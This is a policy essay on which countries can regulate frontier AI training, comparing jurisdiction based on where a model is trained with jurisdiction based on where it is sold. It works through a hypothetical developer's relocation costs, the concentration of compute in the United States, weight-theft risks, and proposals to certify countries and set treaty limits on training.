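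Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement instead. Developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The section on these models states that it does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for developing or releasing them.

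### Models that are never sold, and models that are stolen

For a model that Alder never releases, the EU has to argue that internal use can count as market placement. Country B would not need that argument because its rule would depend only on the training. If a test in week six revealed a serious danger, country B could order the data centre to stop the run the same day, even if the Paris launch had been cancelled.

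However, that authority mostly ends when the training run ends. Once Alder's engineers are using a copy of the weights in country A, country B can still punish a breach of its training rules but has little control over what the engineers do next.

A training-site rule could also reduce the risk of theft. A rule that starts with the first sale may come too late, because a thief could copy Alder's weights in week eight whether or not Alder has sold anything. Country B could require guards, strict limits on who can copy the weights, and a cap on outgoing data. With a cap of 100 megabits a second, sending out two terabytes of weights would take almost two days, which gives the operator some time to notice.

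Security at the data centre does not prevent every leak. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone posted them on a public message board. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked through an employee of a customer with early access. To prevent leaks like these, the host country would have to regulate whom a developer shares its weights with and enforce those rules against people who may be abroad.

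### Alder moves to country C

Suppose country B requires a two-week pause halfway through Alder's run so that outside experts can test the model. At $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 idle chips cost $2.4 million a day, so the pause costs about $34 million. Country C has no such rule, and a data centre there has enough free chips but charges 10% more.

Alder can move the files quickly. The half-trained model and the data needed to resume training might take up 16 terabytes, and 50 trillion tokens of training data another 200. Copying all of it over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes two days. If Alder needs a week in total to set up and check the new cluster, it pays about $18 million for idle chips and $8 million in extra rent for the second half of the run. Moving then costs $26 million and saves a week, if Alder can end its lease in country B. If Alder had known about the pause in advance,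 it could have gone straight to country C for about $17 million in extra rent.

These figures are invented, and there seems to be no good public estimate of what a real move costs. The most important assumption is that country C has 50,000 free chips. Chinese companies were competing to reserve chips abroad in November 2026, so Alder might have to wait. Building a new cluster takes even longer. xAI took about four months to build its first 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis in 2024, which was unusually fast.

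Country B could forbid Alder from taking the half-trained weights abroad, but that would be an export control, which is hard to enforce on a file. The United States planned such a control for the weights of the most advanced models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes, but abandoned it in May 2025.

Country B still has power over the data centre's owner, whose chips may be worth billions of dollars. But the owner wants to keep tenants like Alder, whose run alone brings in about $167 million in rent, and the government presumably wants the investment and tax revenue. A country that competes with its neighbours for data centres therefore has a reason to make its rules weak.

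### Where the chips are

The United States is in a much stronger position than country B. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was there. About 10% was in China, including chips made there, which leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world.

Other measures show the same concentration. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. The two figures for China measure different things, so they do not establish that its share fell. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count gives little indication of how many could train a frontier model.

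The Chinese figures are the least certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

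The larger a developer's training run, the more firmly this concentration ties it to the United States. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of that is outside both the United States and China, other countries have about 3 million. Alder's cluster equals roughly 125,000 H100s, or 4% of that amount, so Alder could probably find enough capacity there. A developer that needed a million would need a third of the capacity in those countries, which is scattered among them and mostly in use already.

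The United States could also track some training runs abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the United States could require them to report on their customers in Malaysia as well as in Texas. Jurisdiction would then depend on where the cloud company is based, and moving a run abroad would be a much less useful way to avoid the rule.

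### Five tests

| Test | Place of training | Market placement |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Can apply before the run begins | Usually applies from the first supply, though it can then cover earlier work |
| Visibility to the regulator | Officials can find the building and measure its power use, but need reports to learn what the chips are doing | Officials can see a public product, but depend largely on the developer for facts about training |
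| Ease of avoidance | Rent chips in another country, if any are free | Give up the customers, or keep the model internal |
| States able to use it | Countries with large clusters, above all the United States | Any country with customers, though small markets have little leverage |
| Harm across borders without a sale | The host can act in advance, but the victim's country cannot | Little help, unless the developer also supplies the model there |

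More countries can use market placement, but perhaps not many more can use it effectively. Using the invented figures for its costs in the EU, Alder would leave any market that provided less than about 5.3% of its revenue. At most 18 markets can each provide that much of one company's revenue, and in practice the number would be far smaller because a few large markets dominate. Smaller countries would have to act together, as EU members do.

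Harm from a model that was never supplied where the harm occurs is difficult to address, whether jurisdiction depends on the place of training or on market placement. Suppose someone steals Alder's model from the data centre in country B and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers in Lyon. Only country B could have inspected the data centre and required better security there, but its taxpayers had little reason to pay to protect a French hospital. If Alder had never supplied the model in the EU, the AI Act's rules for models would probably not have applied. France would have needed some influence over how country B regulated training.

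### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a way for France to get that influence. Governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for training and using advanced civilian AI. It would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that each had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Members would then bar imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries. The place of training would determine whether a product was acceptable, and access to members' markets would give countries a reason to comply.

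Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. If a country falls short, the agency can keep that country's airlines out of the United States without inspecting each one.

Suppose the EU joins the plan and country B does not. Alder cannot sell its model in Paris, however careful it was, because it trained the model in country B. Moving its training to country C would help only if country C is certified, and Alder would then face similar rules there. Country B's government now has a reason to regulate its data centres, because they will otherwise lose tenants that want European customers. Certified countries would also have to license large training runs for models that will never be sold, which an ordinary sales rule cannot cover.

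Members could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries. This would matter most for a developer that never wants to sell anything, because an import ban gives it no reason to comply. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips, so the controls could start there. But many chips could still get through, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought China enough computing power for about five clusters like Alder's.

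Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying a country only if it writes the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments often hesitate to punish a treaty violation because each would rather leave the burden to another. Under this plan the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government would need political effort to stop them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the plan's weakness, which is that if a few large markets left, others could follow.

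Smaller countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, so that each country would not need its own team of specialists. National regulators would inspect the leading developers, partly because governments fear that foreign inspectors would learn trade secrets. The organization might still need some of those secrets to write good standards, and according to the paper, countries would probably withhold them in some cases.

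The evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. According to the paper, the share of countries complying with international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. The paper also cites a 2022 review of international treaties, which found that those with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to work.

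### Objections to the plan

The import ban would be hard to apply to anything but the model itself. Customs officers inspecting a car cannot tell whether an engineer in Stuttgart used an uncertified model to write part of its braking software. Wood certifiers solve a similar problem by tracking timber from the forest to the shop, but a model's weights don't reliably show where the developer trained them, and a company can fine-tune open weights and rename the result. A workable ban would probably have to cover only models and the products built directly on them, which is much narrower than the proposal's wording.

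Certifying countries is also unfair to careful companies in badly regulated countries, which could cause trouble under trade law. The paper argues that the restrictions are lawful on their face, because WTO agreements allow measures to protect health and security and favour international standards. But in the shrimp case, the Appellate Body objected that the United States had excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets merely because the shrimp came from uncertified countries. The plan would be legally safer if Alder could sell in Paris after proving that its own training run in country B met the standard.

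The biggest difficulty is the United States. If it stayed out, members would have to bar models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their own businesses would lose tools they use every day. Washington would probably retaliate. The plan could put real pressure on a country like B, but it could hardly force the country with 72% of AI computing power to join. The June 2026 order suggests that the current administration does not want the kind of licensing system the paper describes.

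### Later treaty proposals

Later proposals have mostly kept the focus on training and relied less on trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews earlier plans including this one, recommends a treaty that would set a computing threshold above which developers need close oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the models, their security and the companies' management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would let officials stop Alder's run in week six even if Alder had no interest in foreign customers.

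The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, went much further in a draft agreement of November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a three-hundredth of the size of Alder's. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for. Trager and colleagues had suggested the same figure as a possible threshold for requiring a licence. The draft deals with relocation more directly than their plan does, because Alder could not escape by moving if inspectors knew where all the large clusters were. But governments would have to accept far more under the draft, including giving up the most capable models and letting foreigners check their data centres.

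Governments have so far agreed to much less. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits its members to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use or regulate AI. It has no provisions for certifying countries, licensing training runs or restricting imports.
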